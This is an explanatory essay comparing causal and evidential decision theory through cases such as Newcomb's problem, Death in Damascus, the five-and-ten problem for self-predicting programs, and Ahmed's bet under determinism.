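In Mary's case, step 2 means that the cases where she shoots and would hit if she shot are the cases where she shoots and hits, which have a probability of 0.04. U* therefore has the same weights as V for every act in every decision problem. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, U* gives the million a weight of 0.99 when the agent considers taking one box, so anyone who adopts U* to rule out Mary's shooting must also take one box. In Fusco's account, adding a norm of learning exactly cancels the effect of adding causal information to the theory.

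The lemma is compatible with the triviality results because it concerns the probability of a conditional given A, while they concern its probability before the agent learns whether A is true. The proof works for any conditional that has the same truth value as its consequent whenever A is true, even the material conditional "not A, or S". Given that Mary shoots, "if I shoot, I will hit" and "if I shot, I would hit" therefore have the same probability on any theory that respects this equivalence. The two kinds of conditional can differ only in cases where A is false, which supply 0.76 of Mary's credence of 0.8 in the subjunctive.

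### Conditionals about chances

The problem also affects Lewis's version of CDT, even though he rejected conditional excluded middle. Fusco notes that the proof needs only strong centering, the principle that no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world itself. She also shows that the lemma extends to the conditionals Lewis used instead, such as "if I did A, the chance of S would be x".

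She assumes that, for any proposed set of chances, either those would be the chances if the agent did A or they would not. This assumption avoids Lewis's objection about unflipped coins. Let Ch(S) be the chance of S once the agent has acted:

1. The credence in S that the agent anticipates is the sum, over all values x, of P(A □→ Ch(S) = x|A) × x.
2. When A is true, the chance that S would have if A were true is the chance that S actually has. So this sum equals the sum of P(Ch(S) = x|A) × x.
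3. By the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances, this second sum is P(S|A).

Fusco's printed proof ends at the second step and leaves the third unstated. The third step is harmless if the chances already reflect the act, because in that case knowing that one did A gives no further information about S.

Suppose Mary's shot has a 0.9 chance of hitting if she does not have the lesion and a 0.1 chance if she does. Her present expectation of the chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. Her expectation of it given that she shoots is (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1) / 0.22, or about 0.25, which is also P(hit|shoot).

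In the abstract of the talk *Counterfactuals, Centering, and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma*, Fusco (2017) concludes that a causal theorist must give up conditionalization, centering, or the view that CDT is distinct from EDT. A causal theorist who accepts the argument from anticipation faces this choice.

### Rejecting the argument from anticipation

A causal theorist can refuse to use the later credence and say that Mary may shoot. On this view, the lemma shows that the argument from anticipation was only the familiar argument for one-boxing in another form. *Smokers and psychos* (Ahmed 2010) similarly argues that Egan's cases don't refute CDT unless Newcomb cases already do.

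Mary's numbers support this reply. If she refrains, her credence in "if I had shot, I would have hit" will rise to 0.76 / 0.78, or about 0.97. Her present credence is the average of the two credences she may end up with, weighted by how likely she is to have each:

0.22 × 0.18 + 0.78 × 0.97 = 0.80

So her present credence of 0.8 already allows for what she expects to learn. Her later credence will be better informed, but this does not by itself favour 0.18, because her later credence will be 0.97 if she refrains. U* uses 0.18 only because that will be her credence if she shoots, and a causal theorist rejects this kind of evidential reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

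The reply is consistent but unsatisfying. Mary would follow CDT's advice to shoot and then, before the bullet landed, expect her shot to cause a disaster. A two-boxer has nothing similar to regret, since taking one box would have left them $1,000 poorer whatever the prediction was. Mary's forecast of her own act may also change while she deliberates, and U would change with it.

*Egan and Agents* tries to keep both of Egan's verdicts by revising EDT instead. It proposes a test for cases in which EDT would mislead the agent. In those cases, the agent replaces its conditional credences with fictive ones that are equal for every act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent therefore gives the million the same probability whichever choice it makes, and so takes both boxes. Mary can keep using 0.18. The difference between the two verdicts depends entirely on the test. The theory needs such a test because,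 by the lemma, the probabilities of subjunctives given the act cannot distinguish Mary's case from Newcomb's.

### Weakening the conditional

One way to keep U* is to reject strong centering. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and it lands heads. A critic of strong centering may say that "if someone flipped it, it would land heads" is still false, because worlds where it lands tails are just as close as the actual one. P(A □→ S|A) could then be lower than P(S|A), and the lemma would fail.

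This does not seem to rescue the middle position. To recommend two-boxing, U* would need weights that no longer favour the million when the agent supposes that it takes one box. But chance plays no part in the step from the choice to the money, so an agent that takes one box and finds the million can hardly deny that if it took one box, it would get the million. The conditionals about chances are no more promising, since rejecting centering for them means denying that an act would produce the chances it actually produced.

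### Updating by imaging

Fusco prefers to give up conditionalization as the rule for an agent's own acts. She argues that it fails for some sentences. Someone who comes to accept "it might rain" should have a credence in rain above 0, even if they had previously ruled out rain. Conditionalizing on a proposition can't produce that change, because it never raises a credence from 0.

She suggests that conditionals about chances also constrain credences directly. After doing A, an agent should set its credence in S to the expected chance of S if it did A, calculated with the credences it had before acting. In the original example, where the lesion alone determines whether Mary hits, her credence in a hit after shooting would be 0.8. Imaging gives the same figure by moving the probability in each "refrains" entry of her table to the "shoots" entry in the same row. An agent that expects to update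 this way can use its later credences before it acts, because U already uses them.

Fusco's rule also covers an agent that does something it was certain it would not do. Suppose someone is certain that she will not buy a raffle ticket, so her credence in winning is 0. If she then buys one of the ten tickets, her credence should rise to 0.1. The rule gives this result, but conditionalization cannot, because it never raises a credence from 0.

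Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* associates conditioning with learning that something is so, and imaging with bringing it about. If you don't know how rich you are, learning that you own a Rolex should make you more confident that you are rich, but bringing it about that you own a Rolex instead of a Timex makes you poorer.

An agent that acts usually both brings about its act and learns of it. When Mary shoots, she also learns that she has shot. A bystander with the same background information would now be about 82% sure that she has the lesion. Mary knows everything the bystander knows, so it is difficult to see why she should stay at 20%. Likewise, an undecided agent that then took both boxes would keep its credence of 0.5 that the million is there, although Stalnaker thought that it should bet that the box is empty.

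The comparison with "might" doesn't remove this worry, because the comparison concerns a special kind of sentence. Unlike the updating rules of Goldstein and Santorio and of McNamara and Zhang, imaging on one's own act changes what one should believe about ordinary facts, such as whether one has a lesion.

### Sure losses

Conditionalization also has the Dutch book argument behind it. A bookmaker who knows that Mary updates by imaging can offer her these bets, with gains and losses in dollars:

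| Bet | Shoots and hits | Shoots and misses | Refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: win $40 if she shoots, lose $10 if she refrains | +40 | +40 | −10 |
| Before: sell for $20 a ticket that pays $100 if she hits, with a refund if she refrains | −80 | +20 | 0 |
| After shooting: buy for $75 a ticket that pays $100 if she hits | +25 | −75 | no bet |
| Total | −15 | −15 | −10 |

Mary loses money whatever happens, even though each bet looks good to her when the bookmaker offers it. The first has an expected gain of $1. In the second, she sells a ticket for $20 and expects it to cost her about $18 if she shoots. After shooting, she thinks the last ticket is worth $80.

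Fusco addresses this objection in *Imaging and the Diachronic Dutch Book*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. According to an abstract for a 2025 talk at the University of Toronto's Language, Epistemology, Metaphysics, and Mind Research Interest Group, the Dutch book is a major obstacle to the view that agents should image on what they bring about, and Fusco aims to counter it.

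Fusco's earlier work suggests a defence. In the example of the two coins, she holds that the price of a conditional bet should depend on whether the bettor makes the condition true or waits to see whether it comes true. The table assumes that Mary bets on her own shooting as if it were outside her control. If Mary instead prices the second bet as someone who will make herself shoot, she expects the ticket to cost her $80 and won't sell it for $20, so she avoids the sure loss. However, the bookmaker can still sell her tickets for $75 after she shoots. By her own figures for the lesion, only about 18 in 100 such tickets would pay out, so she would lose an average of about $57 on each.

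One could also question the theorem behind the Dutch book argument. Gallow explains in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the theorem assumes the things an agent might learn are mutually exclusive, and that without this assumption agents who do not conditionalize can be immune to Dutch books. An abstract in the Logic and Metaphysics Workshop's *Diachronic reasoning with conditionals* describes a hybrid theory by Fusco in which an agent's acts do not form a set of mutually exclusive alternatives. This may give Fusco a way around the theorem, but it would have to apply even to Mary, who seems able to learn only that she shot or that she did not.

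Conditionalizing does not protect a causal theorist from sure losses either. Schwarz discusses a case of Ahmed's in which a predictor has forecast whether an agent will press a button. Pressing wins $1 if the predictor forecast that the agent would not press, and loses $1 if it forecast a press. Not pressing wins nothing. Afterwards the agent can bet that the forecast was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it was not.

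Suppose the agent starts with credence 0.2 that the predictor foresaw pressing. U(press) is 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1, or $0.60, so it presses. If it then conditions on having pressed, it becomes nearly certain that the forecast was right and takes the bet. It loses $0.50 in total whatever the forecast was, which it could have avoided by doing nothing at either stage. An agent that images keeps its credence of 0.2, values the bet at −$1.10 and declines. It avoids the guaranteed loss, but if the predictor is as reliable as the agent believes, it will almost certainly lose $1 instead.

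## Agents that predict their own choice

Before Mary decides, she can estimate how likely she is to shoot. Other agents can also predict their own choices, and a program that can read its own code may be able to work out exactly what it will do. Self-prediction affects V and U differently.

Let p be the credence of an agent in Newcomb's problem that it will take one box. If the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers, the agent's credence that it will take one box and find the million is 0.99 × p. So:

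P(million|one box) = (0.99 × p) / p = 0.99

Since p cancels out, V(one box) is $990,000 whether the agent is 90% sure or only 1% sure that it will take one box. But at p = 0, the formula divides 0 by 0, so V(one box) is undefined.

U(one box) depends on the agent's present credence that the million is there, which is 0.99 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p). U(one box) is $10,000 at p = 0 and rises to $990,000 as p approaches 1. So U has a value even for an act that the agent is certain it will not do, but that value depends on the agent's forecast of its own choice. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast does not affect which act has the higher U, because U(both boxes) changes by the same amount and stays $1,000 higher. In other problems, the act with the higher U depends on the forecast.

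### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Gibbard and Harper. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) adds dollar values to it. You are in Damascus when Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or you can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday Death predicted which city you would be in, and he must go to that city. If you are there tomorrow, you die. Otherwise you survive, which is worth $1,000 to you. The paper makes Death infallible, but here he is right 99% of the time, whichever city you choose.

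Say you are 90% confident that you will stay. The probability that Death is going to Damascus is then:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

Your choice doesn't affect where Death goes, so your chance of surviving would be 0.108 if you stayed and 0.892 if you fled. U(stay) is $108 and U(flee) is $891, so CDT recommends fleeing. Once you expect to flee, however, Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, and CDT recommends staying.

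| Credence that you will stay | Chance of surviving if you stayed | Chance of surviving if you fled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.892 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

V does not have this problem, because the probability of surviving is 0.01 given either that you stay or that you flee. For every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, V(stay) is $10 and V(flee) is $9, so under EDT you should stay and save the dollar.

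James Joyce's solution for CDT, as Soares and Levinstein describe it, is to keep deliberating. Finding out that fleeing has the higher U is evidence that you will flee, and so evidence about where Death is. You should therefore become somewhat more confident that you will flee, recalculate U, and repeat until nothing changes. Your credence that you will stay ends up at about 0.5005, where both acts have the same U. Joyce holds that you may then do either. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar theory, thinks that at this point CDT determines only what you should believe, not which act is rational.

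The same procedure changes CDT's advice to Mary. Her original credence that she will shoot is 0.22, which gives U(shoot) = 6. As she becomes more confident that she will shoot, she becomes more confident that she has the lesion. When her credence that she will shoot reaches about 0.6, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.5 and U(shoot) has fallen to 0, equal to the utility of refraining. So CDT no longer requires her to shoot, though on Joyce's view it still permits her to.

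Soares and Levinstein object that, at the equilibrium in Damascus, each act has a U of about $499.50 even though you know that you will almost certainly die whichever you choose. They support this objection with a case from Ahmed in which fleeing is free and Death is infallible, except that he cannot predict the toss of a truly random coin. For $1 you can buy such a coin and use it to choose your city. This would give you an even chance of surviving, whereas you are certain to die if you choose for yourself. But U(buy the coin) is $499, and the values of U for staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is $500 or more. Under CDT, you should therefore not buy the coin. V, by contrast, is $499 for buying the coin and $0 for staying or fleeing.

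A causal theorist can correctly answer that the coin has no effect on where Death is, but it is still hard to believe that anyone in this position should keep the dollar. The advice depends on giving "if I fled, I would survive" a probability that you know you will abandon as soon as you flee. Using the credence you would have after fleeing would avoid this, but by the collapse lemma it would turn U into V.

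### Rewarding irrationality

One-boxers point out that they are rich. Gibbard and Harper replied that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, so being rich does not show that someone chose rationally. Lewis thought one-boxers would have to accept this reply if a predictor could also openly reward people for failing to maximize V, but he found that this is impossible.

He imagined that the predictor adopts a new policy. It will leave the million only if it predicts that the agent will make the V-irrational choice, whichever that is. If neither choice is V-irrational, it will never leave the million. The agent knows the policy and trusts the prediction. Since $1,000 is worth as much as a 0.001 chance of the million, one-boxing has the lower V when P(million|one box) is less than P(million|both boxes) + 0.001. There are three cases:

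1. **One-boxing has the lower V.** The predictor then rewards one-boxers, so P(million|one box) is about 1 and P(million|both boxes) is about 0. But these probabilities give one-boxing the higher V.
2. **The two choices have the same V.** The predictor then never leaves the million, so both probabilities are 0. But two-boxing is then ahead by $1,000, and there is no tie.
3. **Two-boxing has the lower V.** The predictor then rewards two-boxers, so P(million|both boxes) is about 1 and P(million|one box) is about 0. But these probabilities give two-boxing the higher V.

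No predictor could carry out this policy, because every case leads to a contradiction. A credible promise to reward a choice raises the V of that choice, but it does not raise the U if the reward is already in place. This is why Newcomb's predictor can openly reward people who fail to maximize U. Lewis called the result a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently say that their poverty proves nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

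Some people objected to Lewis's claim that the first case is impossible. An agent could be certain that it will do whatever is V-rational. It would then conclude that there is almost certainly no million for it, and so that the V-rational choice is to take both boxes. Its credence that it will take one box would then be 0, so P(million|one box) would be undefined and the contradiction in the first case would disappear.

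Lewis replied that an agent that is still deliberating is not yet sure what it will do. If it is sure, it has no decision left to make, and the distinction between V-rational and V-irrational acts is undefined for it. If it is not sure, it must be uncertain about its credences, its values or the standard of rationality it will follow. Lewis thought uncertainty about the standard was the most plausible here, and an agent with that uncertainty cannot be certain that it will do the V-rational thing.

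### Does deliberation exclude self-prediction?

Lewis's reply rules out only certainty about one's own choice. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends this restriction as his "weak thesis", that an agent should treat each of its options as a serious possibility while it is choosing. His "strong thesis" is that the agent should have no credences about which option it will choose. Wolfgang Spohn argued for something similar in 1977.

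In Levi's argument, an agent prefers red wine to white, and a bookmaker offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it chooses red. The agent can guarantee a win by choosing red, so it should be willing to pay up to $1 for the ticket. If its credence is its fair betting price, it must be certain that it will choose red. By the weak thesis, white wine is then not one of its options. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every decision, so the principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has credences about its own choice.

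In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between credences and betting prices because a bet can affect the event it is about. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if someone offered him a million dollars to do so. In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) also criticizes the betting arguments. Hájek adds that an agent can be certain it will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, since that may be what it is deliberating about.

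The strong thesis also has odd consequences for other beliefs. Hájek imagines having a twin who he believes will choose exactly as he does. If he had a credence about the twin's choice, he would have the same credence about his own, so on the strong thesis he can't have either. Someone who had a credence yesterday about which wine they would choose tonight would also have to lose it when they started deliberating and get it back when they finished, without learning anything that would justify either change.

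These seem to be good reasons to reject the strong thesis. If it were true, it would be a bigger problem for CDT than for EDT. Levi thinks it undermines both, because he starts from the probability of each choice given each prediction. To calculate the probability of a prediction given a choice, the agent then needs a credence in each prediction, and these credences fix its credence in each choice. He concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem.

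An evidentialist can avoid this by taking P(million|one box) directly from the predictor's record with one-boxers. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes a 1929 passage in which Frank Ramsey held that someone can be confident to some degree that an act would have a certain result without having any definite credence that they will do it. Levi himself accepts theories that evaluate options by such conditional probabilities. If P(S|A) is basic in this way, V might even have a value when the agent's credence in A is 0. A causal theorist can't do something similar in Damascus, because without a credence about whether you will stay, you have no credence about where Death is, and U has no value.

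Joyce agrees with Hájek that agents can have credences about their own acts, but he thinks these credences are unusual. Under the right conditions, believing that you will decide on an act causes you to decide on it, so the belief is evidence for itself. A deliberating agent may therefore disregard other evidence about what it is likely to do. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce uses this idea to defend Newcomb problems against Jeffrey's doubts about whether agents in them choose freely. He holds that agents can create evidence about their acts that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states, and that Newcomb problems are real counterexamples to EDT.

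Liu and Price argue that the disagreement between Ramsey and Joyce is mostly verbal. Ramsey treats an intention as something other than a belief, so for him the agent has no belief about the act until it has formed the intention. Joyce treats the intention as partly a self-fulfilling belief. On both accounts, the agent settles what it will do by deciding, not by weighing evidence about itself.

They may be right about Ramsey and Joyce, but that leaves the substantive question of how these credences should affect a calculation of U. Joyce says that it is always a fallacy to argue "I am likely to do this, so I should", and that the probability of an act should not enter the calculation of its utility. In Damascus it does enter indirectly, through the probability of Death's location. An agent who expects to stay also expects Death to be there, so fleeing looks attractive.

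### Introspection and the correlation between act and state

Some evidentialists have used self-knowledge to argue that EDT recommends taking both boxes. Ellery Eells assumed that the predictor relies on a common cause of the prediction and the choice, and that in a rational agent this cause affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already has all the evidence about the common cause that its choice could provide. Its credence that the million is in the box should then be the same whichever choice it supposes. If so, "if I take one box, I will get the million" and "if I took one box, I would get the million" have the same probability, and V and U are both higher for two-boxing.

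King Solomon could use his temptation in the same way. Philosophers call an inner signal like this a "tickle", and they call knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires a "metatickle". In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) asks whether deliberation would lead an agent to the state that Eells describes.

Brian Skyrms had found that it might not. In his model, the agent gradually becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act currently has the higher V. One-boxing has the higher V when P(million|one box) exceeds P(million|both boxes) by more than 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the difference between these probabilities shrinks to 0 as the agent becomes certain of either choice.

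Suppose, for example, that the gap is 3.92 × x × (1 − x). When the agent is undecided, the gap is 0.98, so one-boxing has the higher V and x falls. When x reaches about 0.00026, the gap is 0.001, the two acts have the same V, and deliberation stops. If x fell any further, two-boxing would have the higher V and x would rise again. The agent therefore remains about 99.97% sure that it will take one box and cannot become certain. It becomes certain of taking both boxes only if it was almost certain of that at the start.

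Huttegger thinks the agent has no reason to stop there, because the gap is still 0.001 and the agent has more to learn about how its choice relates to the prediction. He therefore lets the gap keep shrinking whatever the value of x. If each round of reflection halves an initial gap of 0.98, the gap is about 0.00096 after ten rounds, and V(both boxes) is about $43 higher than V(one box). An agent that was moving towards one-boxing then starts moving towards taking both boxes. Huttegger shows that in models of this kind, the agent ends up certain that it will take both boxes.

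The model shows how EDT could come to recommend two-boxing, but the result depends on the gap shrinking. Huttegger allows that the gap may not close if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how the agent chooses than the agent does. Such an agent thinks something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice, and Huttegger says it does not act "with integrity". Lewis had already objected that decision theory should also advise agents who lack full self-knowledge. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories.

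A one-boxer has a more direct objection. Suppose the predictor has correctly predicted 99% of the one-boxers who reflected on their motives for as long as they liked. An agent that has reflected in the same way still has good reason to set P(million|one box) at 0.99, because the predictor foresaw its reflection too. Introspection removes the correlation between choice and prediction only if the prediction depends on something the agent can discover before it chooses.

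### The five-and-ten problem

A program that can reason about its own code has a different problem with self-knowledge. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. If the agent knew it would take the $10, it could not calculate V for taking the $5 without dividing by 0. Demski and Garrabrant think the worse danger is that the agent takes the $5 because of what it can prove about itself.

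The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. The conditionals are material, so "if I take $10, I get nothing" means "I do not take $10, or I get nothing".

This program looks sensible, but if it searches for long enough it always takes the $5. The explanation uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove that a particular sentence is true if it is provable in that system, then the system can prove the sentence itself. Let L be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing".

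1. Suppose that L is provable. The agent will find the proof, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the $5.
2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of L is true. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is also true, as a material conditional with a false antecedent.
3. So if L is provable, L is true. The agent can work this out from its own code.
4. By Löb's theorem, L is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

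Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and that sentence is true only because it takes the $5. More thinking does not help, since the proof contains no error. They admit that making the $10 the default biased the example slightly. If the agent instead acted on the first proof it found about what each act pays, its choice would depend on the order in which it searched for proofs.

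Ramsey thought that in deliberation "if I do p, q will result" could be read as a material conditional, and Bonanno built a model of deliberation on this reading. But Bonanno assumed that a deliberating agent considers all of its acts possible, which is in effect Levi's weak thesis. The program violates this assumption because it can prove what it will do before it acts.

One repair enforces the assumption with the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes it. If the agent's proofs are reliable, it can never prove that it will not take the $10, because it would then take the $10 and the proof would be wrong. This rules out spurious proofs of this kind. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) argues that full information about an agent may not be enough to predict its free choices, using the example of agents that do the opposite of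 what anyone, including themselves, predicts they will do.

In another repair, the agent looks first for a proof that some act pays $10, then for a proof that some act pays $5, and so on down, and it acts on the first proof it finds. It can easily prove from the code of the universe that taking the $10 pays $10. It won't be misled by a spurious proof that taking the $5 pays $10 if its proof system is reliable, because the agent would act on that proof and receive only $5, making the proof's conclusion false.

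For agents that use probabilities, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, require the agent's model of the world to give every act a positive probability, because an agent cannot condition on an act with probability 0. They acknowledge that this makes the model inaccurate, since the agent's actual policy is deterministic. The requirement prevents division by 0, but it does not guarantee sensible conditional probabilities. If, in the agent's model, it would take the $10 only because of a hardware fault that would also make it drop the money, then V(take $10) is 0 and it will take the $5.

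*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses agents that estimate the probabilities of mathematical statements, including statements about their own output, and finds the same failure in them. One attempted fix is exploration, in which the agent takes each act at random with a small probability. It can then base its estimates for an unusual act on occasions when simpler versions of itself happened to take that act.

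Choosing at random occasionally works well in the five-and-ten problem, but it can change EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor can foresee the agent's usual choice but not its random ones. An agent that usually takes one box gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 when it randomly takes both. An agent that usually takes both gets nothing instead of $1,000 when it randomly takes one. Both agents learn that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Their random choices are independent of the prediction, so conditioning on those choices leads EDT to recommend two-boxing, as CDT does.

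### Embedded Bayesian agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an "embedded Bayesian agent" that predicts both what it will observe and what it will do. The paper starts from the standard theory of reinforcement learning, which treats an agent that learns from rewards as separate from its environment. The embedded agent instead has credences about which universe it lives in, and each of these possible universes includes the agent itself. It updates these credences on both its observations and its own actions.

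An agent's acts can be evidence about the rest of the universe. If another agent comes from the same base model, or has independently arrived at a similar strategy, the first agent's choice is evidence of what the other will do. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that their agents reason in accordance with evidential decision theory (EDT) and can therefore cooperate with exact copies of themselves. The researchers prefer EDT to causal decision theory (CDT), which treats the agent's choice as an independent intervention and ignores such evidence.

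EDT also suits the kind of model these agents learn. A model that predicts acts and observations together directly gives the probability of an observation given an act, which the agent needs to calculate V. To calculate U, the agent needs to know what would happen under an intervention, and a record of past acts and observations may not settle this. Suppose that in a long record, one-boxers find a million and two-boxers find nothing. A predictor may have filled the boxes in advance, or taking both boxes may make the money vanish. Both hypotheses fit the record equally well and give the same V for each act, but one-boxing has the higher U only if taking both boxes makes the money vanish.

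The agent's predictions converge on the truth if its hypotheses include the actual universe, a condition called a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet when several agents are predicting one another. Meulemans and colleagues design agents that meet it, with hypotheses that include every computable universe and higher credences for simpler ones. The agent takes each available act in some computable universe, so no act should have a credence of exactly 0, and V should always be defined.

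The five-and-ten problem may still arise in a milder form. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. They also define a stricter equilibrium that depends on the true similarities between agents, but their convergence result is for the subjective one. Observations can correct an agent's beliefs about the acts it takes, but its beliefs about acts it never takes may still depend on its initial credences. An agent that expected to get nothing by taking the $10 bill could keep taking the $5 and never learn that it was wrong.

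## Subjunctive conditionals for deterministic agents

An agent that does not know what it will choose may still believe that the past has already settled its choice. Determinism is the view that the laws of nature, together with the complete state of the world at any one time, fix everything that happens. If determinism is true and you take both boxes, there is no possible world with the same past and the same laws in which you take only one. To suppose that you took one box, we also have to suppose that the past or the laws were different.

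### A small miracle or a different past

Gallow presents the difficulty as a conflict between claims that all seem true. If you had chosen differently, nothing would have broken a law of nature, and the universe would still have begun in the same way. But under determinism, the same beginning and unbroken laws guarantee the same choice, so these two claims together imply that if you had chosen differently, you would have chosen exactly as you did.

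Lewis gave up the claim that our laws would still have held if you had chosen differently. On his account, the nearest worlds where you choose differently share our past until shortly before the choice. Then a "small miracle" happens, a local breach of our laws that is just enough to change your choice. For example, a neuron fires that did not actually fire. After that, events follow our laws again.

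Cian Dorr and several other philosophers give up the claim that the world would have begun the same way. On their view, the nearest worlds where the agent chooses differently obey our laws throughout, so they must differ from ours all the way back. The differences can be microscopic and impossible to notice before the moment of choice, so this reading holds the visible features of the past fixed.

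The same choice is usually best under both readings, because few prizes depend on a stray neuron firing or on the exact state of the early universe. But a bet can make a prize depend on such things.

### Ahmed's bet

Arif Ahmed devised a bet on whether the past determined the bettor's choice, and *Causal Decision Theory is false* develops it in detail. The bettor, Suzie, is certain that determinism is true. She must raise or lower her hand, and each act commits her to a bet on F, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

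| | F is true | F is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | +$10 | −$1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | +$1 | −$10 |

If Suzie lowers her hand, then the past determined that she would, so F is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, F is false and she loses $1. She can work this out beforehand, so she is certain of the indicatives "If I lower my hand, I will win $1" and "If I raise my hand, I will lose $1." V is therefore $1 for lowering and −$1 for raising, so under EDT she should lower her hand.

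The subjunctive conditionals differ from the indicative ones. Suppose Suzie is in fact going to lower her hand, so F is true. On Lewis's reading, the nearest world where she raises it has the same distant past as ours, and a miracle makes her raise her hand. F is still true there, because it describes that past and refers to our laws rather than the laws of that world. "If I raised my hand, I would win $10" is therefore true. Now suppose she is in fact going to raise her hand, so F is false. F is also false in the nearest world where she lowers it, so "If I lowered my hand, I would lose $10" is true.

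Let c be Suzie's credence that she will lower her hand. Because she is certain of determinism, c is also her credence in F.

U(raise) = c × $10 + (1 − c) × (−$1) = 11c − 1

U(lower) = c × $1 + (1 − c) × (−$10) = 11c − 10

U(raise) exceeds U(lower) by $9 whatever c is, so CDT recommends the bet that Suzie is certain to lose. For example, if she is 90% sure that she will lower her hand, U(raise) is $8.90 and U(lower) is −$0.10. The $10 prize contributes to U(raise) only through cases in which she lowers her hand, and she does not collect it in those cases.

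The paper adds that Suzie could win by raising her hand only if something broke the laws of nature. Raising her hand therefore amounts to betting at ten to one that the laws will fail in the next few minutes, even though she is certain they won't.

The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, so a committed two-boxer might accept the verdict. But two-boxing has many defenders, whereas everyone who heard about Suzie's bet, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred to lower their hand. That included causal theorists, who denied that their theory recommends otherwise. Determinism is also a respectable belief, whereas Richard Jeffrey thought only a "space cadet" would believe in a supernatural predictor.

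The problem remains even for someone who denies that people can choose freely in a deterministic world, because a similar bet works with laws that involve chance. Suppose Suzie wins $3 for raising her hand if the past favoured lowering it, and loses $1 if the past favoured raising it. If she lowers her hand, she wins $1 in the first case and loses $3 in the second. Suppose she is also 80% confident, whichever act she considers, that the past favoured that act. Raising then loses $0.20 on average and lowering gains $0.20, but U is still $2 higher for raising.

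If we let the past vary instead of the laws, CDT gives the right advice about Ahmed's bet. If Suzie raised her hand, the world in 10 million BC would have been slightly different, F would have been false, and she would have lost $1. But this reading has trouble with a bet that Gallow describes, in which an agent is certain that the universe began in a particular state. Betting on that state pays $10 if the universe began in it and nothing otherwise. Betting against it pays $1 if the universe began in it and $11 otherwise.

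An agent that backs the state gets $10. But if it had bet against the state, the universe would have begun differently and the agent would have got $11. An agent that bets against the state gets $1, and would have got nothing if it had backed the state. U is therefore $1 higher for betting against something the agent is certain of.

### Elga's dilemma

In 2022 Adam Elga turned this pair of difficulties into a proof, which Fusco sets out in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. An agent has a high credence, say 0.9, in a deterministic theory, D. Let H be the proposition that the universe began in one of the states from which D leads to the agent's raising its hand. The agent may face either of these problems:

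- **A bet on the laws.** Raising its hand pays $100 if D is true. Lowering it pays $100 if D is false.
- **A Newcomb problem.** The agent gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever it does, and an extra $1,000 if it lowers its hand.

It seems obvious that the agent should raise its hand in the bet on the laws. CDT requires it to lower its hand in the Newcomb problem, since it cannot influence how the universe began. Elga proved that no single credence function can support both verdicts if the extra prize can be as small as we like. He assumes that when we suppose an act, we give no weight to the combinations that D rules out, which are lowering the hand when D and H are both true and raising it when D is true and H is false.

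Suppose we hold the past fixed, so that H has the same probability, h, whichever act the agent supposes. If the agent supposes that it raises its hand, D can be true only where H is true, so D has a probability of at most h. If it supposes that it lowers its hand, D must be false wherever H is true, so "D is false" has a probability of at least h. Betting against D is then at least as good as betting on it, however strong the evidence for D.

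If we hold the laws fixed, D keeps its probability of 0.9. H has a probability of at least 0.9 if the agent raises its hand and at most 0.1 if the agent lowers it. In the Newcomb problem, U is at least $900,000 for raising and at most $101,000 for lowering, so the agent raises its hand and gives up the extra $1,000, as a one-boxer would.

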